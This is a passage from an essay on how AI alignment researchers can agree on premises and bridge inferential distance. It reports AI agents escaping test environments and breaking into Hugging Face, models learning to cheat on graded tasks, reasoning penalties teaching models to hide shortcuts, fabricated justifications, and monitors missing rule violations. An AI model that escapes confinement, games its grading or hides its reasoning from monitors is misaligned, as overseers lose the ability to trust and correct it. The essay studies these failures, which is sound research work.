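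Independence matters in the fourth step because researchers easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two experiments each produce a result that is five times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. If the experiments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 25, and a researcher who started at even odds should now be about 96% confident. If both depend on the same doubtful measurement, the second may add almost nothing, and the researcher should stay near the 83% justified by the first. The people who judge the evidence belong to the field and may share its blind spots, so results from teams with different methods and different employers deserve extra weight.

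Asking whether any competent researcher rejects a premise is circular if the field counts people as competent only when they accept it. An editor can avoid this by first judging the dissenters on their other work, ideally with referees who don't know their opinion on the premise. The opposite danger is that one stubborn person gets a veto. Kuhn wrote that historians can find people who resisted a new theory for unreasonably long, such as Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston after most chemists had accepted oxygen, but cannot find the exact point at which such resistance becomes unscientific. An editor should therefore judge the dissenters' arguments rather than their number, and keep a premise open as long as any objection to it remains unanswered.

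When much other work depends on a premise, researchers have at least as good a reason to challenge it as to protect it, because an error there would do the most damage. People often see only the reason to protect it. A single research group can reasonably protect the central assumptions that Lakatos called its hard core, because rival groups will look for their weak points. If the whole field protected the same premise, nobody would be looking for its weak points. A field therefore has good reason to make everyone learn a premise that much work depends on, and to pay some people to test it.

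The time that researchers save by not arguing for a premise is easy to overestimate. Let *n* be the number of papers that would have to argue for it, *c* the cost to each, *p* the probability that the premise is false, and *L* the extra loss if it is false and the field has turned away the people who would have shown this. Requiring belief pays only if

*n* × *c* > *p* × *L*

Suppose that defending a premise would take half a day for each of 200 papers a year, or 100 working days in all, and that a false premise would waste a year's work by 50 people, or about 10,000 days. The field should then require researchers to believe the premise only if its chance of being false is below 1%. But researchers can instead write "we assume this" and cite the best defence, which takes perhaps five minutes. That adds up to about two days across the 200 papers, so the chance of error would have to be below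 0.02% to justify requiring belief. Seminars are harder to protect because one doubter can use up the hour, but the chair can announce that today's discussion assumes the premise without asking anyone to believe it.

The distinction between fact and value also needs care, because people can share a value and still apply it differently. Besides the example of the physicists who disagreed about simplicity, Kuhn gave a historical one in a 1973 lecture. Astronomers who valued accuracy had no reason to prefer Copernicus's Sun-centred system to Ptolemy's Earth-centred one until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Those who valued consistency had a reason to prefer Ptolemy's system, because it fitted the physics of the time. Those who valued simplicity had a reason to prefer Copernicus's system if they compared how much machinery each system needed to explain the planets'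 broad movements, but not if they compared the work of calculating a planet's position.

Kuhn thought it was useful for scientists to apply their shared values differently. If they all applied them in the same way, they would all switch to a new theory at once or none of them would, and nobody would develop a promising theory before it was good enough to replace the old one. A field can therefore require its members to care about accuracy and simplicity, but requiring everyone to rank them the same way would harm the field. It can also require honesty about data, though as a rule of conduct rather than an experimental finding.

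### What Yudkowsky and Christiano both took as given

A quick way to find premises that every researcher might have to accept is to read two competent opponents and note what neither disputes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) that people are on course to build AI that kills everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised version. The best-known reply, Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

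Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to go far beyond human ability, with no natural stopping point near our own level. They also thought that training a system to score well on some measure does not reliably give it the goal of doing what the measure rewards. Yudkowsky's example was evolution, which selected humans only for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Christiano added that once a system is capable enough, a very wide range of goals could lead it to behave well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Both agreed that people would probably lose control of the future if very powerful systems with the wrong goals were running.

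The main scientific dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about how much researchers can learn before alignment has to succeed. Yudkowsky thought that moving to a highly intelligent system is a drastic change, so many faults would first appear when they were already dangerous. Christiano expected developers to keep training systems as the systems' abilities gradually grew. He also thought researchers could study deceptive behaviour in advance, and they have since done so. He agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but denied that this stops people from learning from earlier failures.

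Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about instrumental convergence than their tone suggests. Christiano's point about preserving influence is an example of it, since preserving influence would serve many different motives. But he called Yudkowsky's reasoning about such incentives too sloppy to support confident conclusions.

We should not give too much weight to the agreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because they had argued with each other for years within the same small community and their views are hardly independent. Even a sympathetic reader can doubt some of the points they share. One researcher who replied to Christiano agreed with almost everything but hesitated over the claim that a system will learn how its world works more readily than it will learn to be nice. He wanted to know how the system had been trained.

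### Five alignment premises

The table applies the procedure to five premises. The last column gives a stronger or weaker wording that would get a different verdict.

| Premise | Researchers must | Main reason | Wording with a different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can exceed human ability | Accept it | AI systems have already done so in demanding intellectual work | "AI will soon exceed people at everything" (know) |
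| High ability does not guarantee good goals | Accept it | One capable system that does what its makers tried to prevent is enough | "Any level of ability can go with any goal" (know) |
| Instrumental convergence | Know it | The argument is strong for agents with stable goals, but competent people doubt that trained models are such agents | "Some AI agents seek extra access to finish a task" (accept) |
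| Training on behaviour can teach a model to hide a fault | Accept it | Several teams have produced the effect in different models | "Such training always teaches hiding" (reject) |
| Methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones | Know it | Competent people disagree, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet | "Some methods have worked on several generations of models" (accept) |

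In 2022 Yudkowsky supported the premise about ability with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The objection that Go is a narrow game became much weaker in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #178* that AI systems were suddenly solving many old problems in mathematics. The survey in which most respondents doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI does not count against the premise, because it concerned one route to AGI rather than whether AI can exceed people at all.

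AI developers have sometimes stated their premises openly. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a paper on its approach to AGI safety, and Mowshowitz reports in *On Google's Safety Plan* that the paper listed its core assumptions. One was that there is no human ceiling on AI's abilities. Another was that the current way of developing AI will continue for a while. A reader could accept the first and reject the second.

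The premise that ability does not guarantee good goals is modest. In July 2026, highly capable OpenAI agents escaped from the test environments in which the company had tried to confine them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, their successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so greater ability gave no protection.

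Yudkowsky states a stronger version, that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal. Some philosophers believe instead that a fully rational agent would see what is right and want to do it. A break-in by imperfect reasoners can't refute a claim about perfect ones, so the strong version remains unsettled. Researchers on either side can accept the modest version.

The Hugging Face break-in also looks like a case of instrumental convergence, because access to more computers is useful for many goals. But the agents may just have picked up a habit of cheating in training. Developers train models on huge numbers of automatically graded tasks, and when a task is badly designed, cheating can be the only way to succeed. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers tested the effect of such tasks by training a version of Claude on the worst ones they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries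 Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. On other tasks it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did either only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

If Hacker Opus wanted access because access helps with almost any goal, we would expect it to seek access outside graded tasks too. Its behaviour looks more like a habit. This supports the shutdown paper's reviewer's doubt about today's models, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about agents that carry their goals from one situation to another. Researchers will misread much of the field's work if they don't know the argument for instrumental convergence, but they have evidence to cite if they reject it for language models.

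### Can training teach a model to hide a fault?

The premise about hidden faults has the best experimental evidence of the five. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run separate from its products, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, and the claim that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% comes from this figure. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

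Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in the run, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects the real number of shortcuts, a comparable stretch at the end would contain 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought the penalty was working well.

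Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

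Other teams have found similar effects. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used a second model to read the first one's reasoning and built its verdicts into the training. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with much more of it, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found something similar in openly available models without punishing suspicious reasoning. The training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt, perhaps because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written.

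Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measures the gap between a model's reasoning and the real causes of its answers. The researchers gave models hints about test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports the results in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented justifications.

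Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have criticised this way of measuring honesty. As Exame reports, they showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps of an explanation without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures. This makes Anthropic's percentages less certain, and perhaps Google's 36.4% too, since that figure also depends on what a model mentions. The comparison between Google's two runs is much less affected, because the same kind of measurement gave different results with and without the penalty.

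Training can also make models more open. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a method that teaches a model to report when a cue in the question has influenced its answer. The trained models still took shortcuts but almost always reported them. This result rules out the claim that training on behaviour always teaches models to hide what influences their answers. Results from several laboratories, which used different models and different training, still support the weaker premise that it can, so a paper that denied this premise would need a very good explanation.

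### Will today's methods work on stronger models?

The premise about stronger models has evidence on both sides. The security start-up Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's two newest models had 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates of at least 10%. Developers can evidently reduce a known fault while making their models more capable. But they change their methods from one generation to the next, so a better score doesn't show that the old methods still work. Benchmark scores also leave out any cheating that the graders don't notice.

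In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes an experiment that bears more directly on the premise. Researchers trained a strong model, such as GPT-4, on feedback from a much weaker one, such as GPT-2, and under some conditions the strong model outperformed the weaker one. The result is encouraging because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment is still an analogy, though, because both models were weaker than the systems people worry about.

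A less encouraging result comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it read records of tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules, and 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the developers' best monitoring methods. It helped in other tests, and OpenAI did not publish how many records this comparison used. But Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says its safety team is preparing for a time when the method stops working. The team would then rely more on AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if its goals are bad.

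Researchers also disagree about how far the effects of training spread. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Astral Codex Ten reports that some people, including Yudkowsky, found this hopeful, because if one bad habit can spoil a model's whole character, a few good examples might improve it just as broadly. Hacker Opus's bad habits stayed within graded tasks, which makes that less likely. Competent researchers can look at these results and disagree about whether today's methods will carry over or fail. An editor should let both sides publish and ask each which result would change their mind.

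### Value judgements inside factual claims

Several of the five premises contain words such as "good" and "fault", which both describe facts and express values. Dung argues that experimental alignment research is strongly value-laden, both because it uses such words and because errors in it are likely and can have serious consequences for society.

The argument from error comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Scientists must decide how much evidence to demand before they report a finding, and the decision should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a researcher has to report whether a model has a dangerous fault. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a missed fault, and *p* the probability that the fault is there. A researcher who wants to keep the expected harm low should raise the alarm if

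*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed fault would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the researcher should raise the alarm when the probability of a fault is above 10%. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two researchers could therefore agree that the evidence puts the probability at 30% and still give opposite reports, because one uses the 10% threshold and the other uses the 50% threshold.

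Dung takes his other argument from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who calls a claim "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation but defines one of its terms by a value judgement. In 2022 Anthropic researchers reported that they had made language models more capable without making them less aligned. By "aligned" they meant roughly helpful and harmless, as judged by paid raters. If you think long, demanding answers help people more than raters suppose, you may reasonably doubt that the models were as aligned as the researchers reported.

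An obvious reply is that engineers can find out how to make a system pursue a given goal and leave the choice of goal to others. Dung answers that alignment researchers don't usually present their work this way. None of the abstracts of the experimental papers he discusses identifies any of its assumptions as ethical. He admits that only a comprehensive review could show how common this is, and he discusses only a handful of papers that he chose himself. Still, the reply is more useful as advice than as a defence of current practice. Authors could say whose judgement of harmlessness they used and check whether their result would hold under someone else's.

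Values affect some findings more than others. People with very different politics can agree that Google's model took more shortcuts without mentioning them, because they only need to agree on what the task required. They are much less likely to agree that a model is "safe enough to release". Alignment researchers may also disagree about what "good for humanity" means once they try to define it precisely enough to measure. This would undermine the claim, made by some of them, that everyone in the field wants AI that is good for humanity and is confused only about how to achieve it.

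A reviewer may therefore insist that authors state their definitions and how much evidence they required, but should not reject a paper for weighing harms differently, and authors cannot use their values to dismiss a factual result. Dung also wants more criticism from outside the field, including from the public, and more influence for people without strong commercial interests. The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models show why this matters, because OpenAI temporarily allowed the institute to process the models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

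### Sharing problems instead of beliefs

The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa has suggested a way to build shared foundations without first asking anyone to accept a premise. Kuhn argued that paradigms gain acceptance by solving problems that people already consider urgent, so Kwa advises researchers to find problems that every cluster of alignment researchers considers important and work on them using their own concepts. He counts five clusters and names a leading member of each, including Nate Soares of MIRI and David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks.

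A good candidate is the problem of detecting a fault that a model has learned to hide. Yudkowsky put it on his list, Christiano thought researchers could study it in advance, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run experiments on it. If the shutdown paper's theorem correctly predicted which models would secretly resist shutdown, the reviewer would have to take the stable-goals premise more seriously, without anyone having to require it.

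However, the problems everyone recognises may be the easiest ones to work on. Yudkowsky complained that most people in AI safety choose problems where they can appear to succeed, and Christiano agreed that researchers drift towards whatever is most tractable. If one cluster is right about a problem that the other four do not see, a field that funded only shared problems would miss it. Kwa's suggestion is therefore more useful for predicting which successes will persuade other researchers than for deciding which projects a funder should refuse.

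Kwa offered his advice as an alternative to that of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, who thinks people in a field without a paradigm must put a lot of effort into explaining their ways of thinking. Kwa believes impressive results do more to win people over. But researchers need to understand some of another cluster's concepts before they can find out what its members consider urgent or recognise a solution, so some explanation is still necessary.

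## How inferential distance arises and how to shorten it

Inferential distance is the number of concepts and steps a listener must learn before they can understand an argument as its author means it. The less background two researchers share, the more explanation they need. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, gives the example of explaining the evidence for evolution. A physicist who has never studied biology could follow it quickly, because they already know what counts as evidence and why scientists prefer natural explanations. Someone with no scientific education would have to learn those things first, and a short conversation would probably not be enough.

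The shutdown paper's reviewer could be in either position regarding stable goals, and the author can't tell which if the reviewer writes only "unconvincing".

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people habitually underestimate inferential distance. He traced the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200 and had no writing. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink water. Everyone knew the same concepts, so an explanation rarely had to add more than one. Anyone who said something with no obvious support was a liar or a fool, and Yudkowsky thinks people still react to unfamiliar arguments as if the speaker were one or the other.

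He gives no evidence for this history, and it is questionable, since an experienced tracker presumably knew plenty that a child in the same band could not have absorbed in one step. But his practical claim doesn't depend on the history. He says that a clear argument has to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and supply every step from there, and that people who explain things badly usually go back one step when they need to go back at least two.

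In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned from Newton and Einstein to take simplicity very seriously. To most other people, simplicity is only a mild point in a theory's favour. They decide that the biologist is arrogant, the biologist decides that they are idiots, and neither side suspects that the argument is missing a step.

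Yudkowsky generalised from failed explanations he had seen. Since the 1970s, psychologists and sociologists have collected better evidence of how such failures happen.

### Why experts misjudge their listeners

In an experiment by Newton (1990), people chose a popular tune and tapped its rhythm for a listener. The tappers expected half the listeners to recognise the tune, but listeners recognised only 2 tunes out of 150, or 1.3%. Popular accounts, such as the one in the Monday Morning Memo, usually give 3 out of 120.

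Newton also asked observers who knew the tune but had never tapped or listened themselves. They too predicted 50%, so knowing the tune was enough to cause the tappers' mistake, without the effort or pride of performing. A scientific paper gives its readers much more to go on than tapping, which removes almost everything that makes a tune recognisable, so we shouldn't expect authors to be wrong by a factor of nearly forty.

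Psychologists call this mistake the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022) studied it in four experiments with trivia questions. In their account, people can't see what others know, so they guess from cues such as whether they can answer the question themselves. An expert can answer nearly all the basic questions in a field, so this cue is useless for predicting what a newcomer knows.

People also fail to notice the problem. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants predicted how well uninformed people would perform, and they valued extra information even when having it reduced their earnings. An author who wants to know where newcomers will get lost should probably ask someone who learned the material last month, but is unlikely to see the need.

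Savitsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups that had completed a friendship-building exercise overestimated their ability to communicate covertly more than groups of strangers did. If the same is true of research groups, members of one alignment school may understand each other less well than they think.

### Skills that nobody writes down

An expert who knows exactly what a reader lacks might still be unable to supply it in writing. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully write down, by looking at how laboratories copied a gas laser called the TEA laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from people who had built a working laser. None succeeded from written sources alone or through a go-between who had not built one.

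In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained what was missing. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show lengths, so people who worked from it sensibly put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

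Such gaps can last for decades. Russian physicists measured how long sapphire keeps vibrating, but nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurement for 20 years, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001). Collins attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

Alignment researchers also have skills of this kind. An interpretability researcher learns from experience which striking patterns in a network will disappear when somebody retrains it, and a theorist learns which simplifications are harmless. The reviewer of the shutdown paper may regard "assume one stable goal" as a blunder, while people in agent foundations see it as a harmless simplification, like a physicist's frictionless surface. The agent foundations researchers may be wrong, but the paper probably doesn't explain how they made that judgment, because they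 learned to make it by working alongside one another.

Collins also argued in 1974 that the social circles sociologists had identified among scientists were unlikely to match the groups that share a paradigm. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring a shared paradigm from co-authorship networks. Two people can write a paper together by dividing up the work, without either learning how the other judges a result.

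### Words that change meaning between groups

A missing concept is harder to notice when both sides use the same word. To an engineer, an "agent" may be any program that takes actions by itself, such as one that books flights. In agent foundations, an agent is something that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. An engineer who reads that "agents resist shutdown" may think of the flight-booking program and find the sentence absurd.

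Two experts in Severin Field's survey of AI experts seem to have meant different things by "AI". Asked about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, one objected that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another said the biggest misconception was that the warnings were only about language models. The first expert was talking about present systems, while the second had future ones in mind.

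Kuhn thought some differences in meaning go deeper than this. He called rival paradigms incommensurable, a term from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both, yet we can still tell that the diagonal is longer. Kuhn thought scientists can similarly compare two theories without having a neutral language in which to state both. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Copernicus made the Earth a planet and the Moon its satellite. Translating the old word "planet" as the new one turns true sentences into false ones, and no other single word will do, because the old astronomers grouped the heavenly bodies differently.

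The philosopher Donald Davidson objected in 1974 that Kuhn explained the old ideas well in modern English, so they can't be untranslatable. Kuhn replied that he had taught his readers part of an old language, which is different from translating it. A reader can learn to use "planet" as Ptolemy did without having a modern word that means the same thing. Kuhn seems right on this point, but his reply also makes incommensurability much less alarming. Understanding is still possible, but it is slow because the reader has to learn several connected terms together.

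In agent foundations, "goal", "agent" and "optimisation" depend on one another. A reader who looks up "goal" finds a definition that mentions agents, and the definition of "agent" in turn mentions goals. Newcomers usually learn all three from worked examples, the way Kuhn said students of mechanics learn "force" and "mass" along with Newton's second law.

### The arithmetic of a long argument

Misunderstandings matter more when each step of an argument depends on the one before. The worry behind the shutdown paper can be written as eight steps:

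1. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on some measure.
2. A system can score well for more than one reason.
3. It may therefore acquire a goal its developers did not intend.
4. As systems become more capable, training will favour those that plan over long periods.
5. A system that plans well will pursue the same goal from one situation to the next.
6. It will achieve less of that goal if people shut it down.
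7. It will therefore resist shutdown if it can.
8. If it expects people to watch for resistance, it will hide its intention to resist.

Suppose an author explains each step well enough for a listener to understand it with probability 0.9, and that success at one step tells us nothing about the others. The chance that the listener understands the whole argument is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If each step of a seven-step argument is clear to 90% of the audience, and following one step doesn't change the odds of following the next, more than half the audience will get lost before the end. The share who follow the whole argument could be higher in practice, because people who follow the first steps are usually better than average at following the rest. If the same tenth of the audience got lost at every step, the other 90% would understand everything.

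Now take a listener who understands all eight steps perfectly. This listener thinks each one has a 90% chance of being true, given the steps before it. The listener's probability that all eight are true is again

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The second listener has no inferential distance left to cross but thinks the argument probably fails somewhere. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, so the listener's confidence in it could be above 43%.) The two cases can produce the same average credence. If 43 people in a room of 100 understand the argument and fully believe it, and the other 57 miss a step and give it no credence, the average is 43%. It is also 43% if all 100 understand the argument and doubt each step a little. More explanation would help the first audience but would only repeat the argument to the second.

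Sharing evidence doesn't always bring people closer to agreement either. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) point out that the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs further apart if they have different background assumptions about what it means. Suppose two researchers each give a model a 50% chance of being honest, and it passes an honesty test. One believes that honest models pass 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30%, so she should now be 75% confident that the model is honest. The other believes that dishonest models prepare for tests and pass 95% of the time, while honest ones sometimes blunder and pass only 80%, so his confidence should fall to about 46%. Both understand the test result, so they would do better to discuss how dishonest models behave in tests than to explain the result again.

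Freeborn and colleagues found some support for this in 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people invite others to change their minds. People were more likely to revise their beliefs when the other side made concessions and showed empathy, and less likely when it challenged them directly or deflected. This correlation doesn't establish that the concessions caused the change, because people may be more willing to concede points to someone who already seems open to persuasion.

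### Do AI researchers doubt the danger because they haven't heard the argument?

If inferential distance explains why many AI experts aren't worried about catastrophic risk, then experts who know the safety literature should be more worried than those who don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed experts to check this. (P(doom) is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. Only about ten came from safety researchers, and Field knew most of them through the Cambridge fellowship during which he ran the survey. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

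Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Idea | Had heard of it at most | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount or more |
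|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had at most heard the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably a good many more, although Field's abstract states that only 21% had. Experts were also unfamiliar with ideas closer to their own work. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in statistical modelling.

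The experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The second gap is small, because at most 23 people (21% of the sample) knew instrumental convergence, and it would close if two or three of them changed their answers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

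Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. However, the correlation between familiarity and worry does not show which causes which. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation, since they know the terms and presumably chose their jobs partly because they were worried.

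Someone can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Among respondents, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A survey that tests vocabulary will therefore make researchers seem further apart than they are.

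Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, so his reading experiment could in principle have shown whether explanation changes minds. Three passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose passage was a vivid scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the warnings raised concern no more than the article did.

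Field takes this as a sign that experts have stable worldviews. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also fits both explanations of the experts' doubts. A few minutes of reading is too short to close a long inferential distance, and it wouldn't persuade someone who had already understood the argument and rejected it.

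A live event seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, covers an evening at Harvard in March 2026. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He and Kestin, a member of Harvard's physics department, then discussed objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%.

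Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. We would expect this pattern if the event supplied missing steps to people who lacked them, but also if newcomers defer to a confident speaker or feel pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares didn't ask anyone to explain the argument, so we can't distinguish between these explanations. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a large increase after one hour with one main speaker, who was also a co-author of the study.

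The Harvard results also complicate Field's explanation, because people who knew less about AI risk were no less worried. Before the event, their estimates were similar to those of people who knew more. Afterwards, those who had known least were the most worried. This audience was self-selected and may not resemble AI researchers.

### A long conversation that left the gap open

Two specialists can talk for hours and still be unsure what the other means. Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) is the transcript of a typed conversation, moderated by Soares, in which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo discussed how useful AI would become for science before it became dangerous. Ngo and Yudkowsky had already had several such exchanges.

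Ngo argued that AI would be better at scientific research than a "village idiot" before it reached general intelligence. About fifteen minutes later, Yudkowsky wondered whether they were picturing different people. Ngo was happy to use someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, while Yudkowsky thought the argument needed something more like *Homo erectus* with language. They could have cleared this up by defining the phrase when Ngo first used it.

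Other gaps were harder to close. Yudkowsky had specific ideas about how to build general intelligence but would not share them, because a correct theory would be dangerous to publish. He also worried that one of his abstract points made sense only to people with some experience of making discoveries, which sounds much like Collins's tacit knowledge. In both cases Ngo had no way to check the missing steps. Ngo also had a substantive objection to Yudkowsky's claim that learning any specifics would move him in a predictable direction. He said that specifics had already moved him the other way. The more he learned about how humans overtook chimpanzees, the more he attributed it to a sharp cultural shift that would not happen in AI training.

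Ngo and Yudkowsky made little progress in finding a test on which they would predict different results. Ngo suggested giving somebody an economics textbook for a month and comparing the person's answers with those of GPT-3, a language model of the time. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair, since GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and mostly irrelevant to scientific talent. He also distrusted peer review, so he would not have accepted an AI that wrote well-reviewed papers as proof that he was wrong. Ngo said that this was not unreasonable, but that it made such tests harder to find.

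Soares wanted Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky's view so that Yudkowsky could object wherever the paraphrase seemed wrong. Ngo said he wasn't sure he had learned much about the view in that round. He learned more from discussing what it would take to invent nanotechnology. Afterward he said Yudkowsky's position felt more compelling, though he suspected this was partly an intuition that intelligence is magic. An author trying to explain a view would probably do better to work through one example in detail than to restate the general principle.

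### Ways to shorten the distance

The cheapest remedy is to stop after each step and ask whether the listener has understood. In the calculation above, each explanation succeeded nine times out of ten. If the author notices every failure and explains that step once more, again with a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting a step across rises to 0.99, and the chance of getting all eight across is

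0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

Explaining whatever went wrong a second time thus raises the success rate from 43% to 92%. A teacher can do this in a seminar, but authors can't respond to each reader of a paper, so they have to find the difficult steps before they publish. They could give a draft to two or three people from another group and ask them where they got lost.

An ordered syllabus addresses the same problem for a whole course. Its author lists the concepts each reading assumes and orders the readings to introduce those concepts one or two at a time. This works well for students, who have months to read, but a machine learning professor who reviews one alignment paper a year won't take the course. Readings chosen by one school will also tend to leave out concepts that another school thinks essential, and students may pick up their mentors' assumptions without noticing.

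Glossaries help when groups use one word in different ways. An entry for "agent" could give both meanings and say whether the flight-booking program counts under each. A glossary stops helping when several terms depend on one another, as in Kuhn's example of the planets. Readers then need a worked problem that uses all of the terms.

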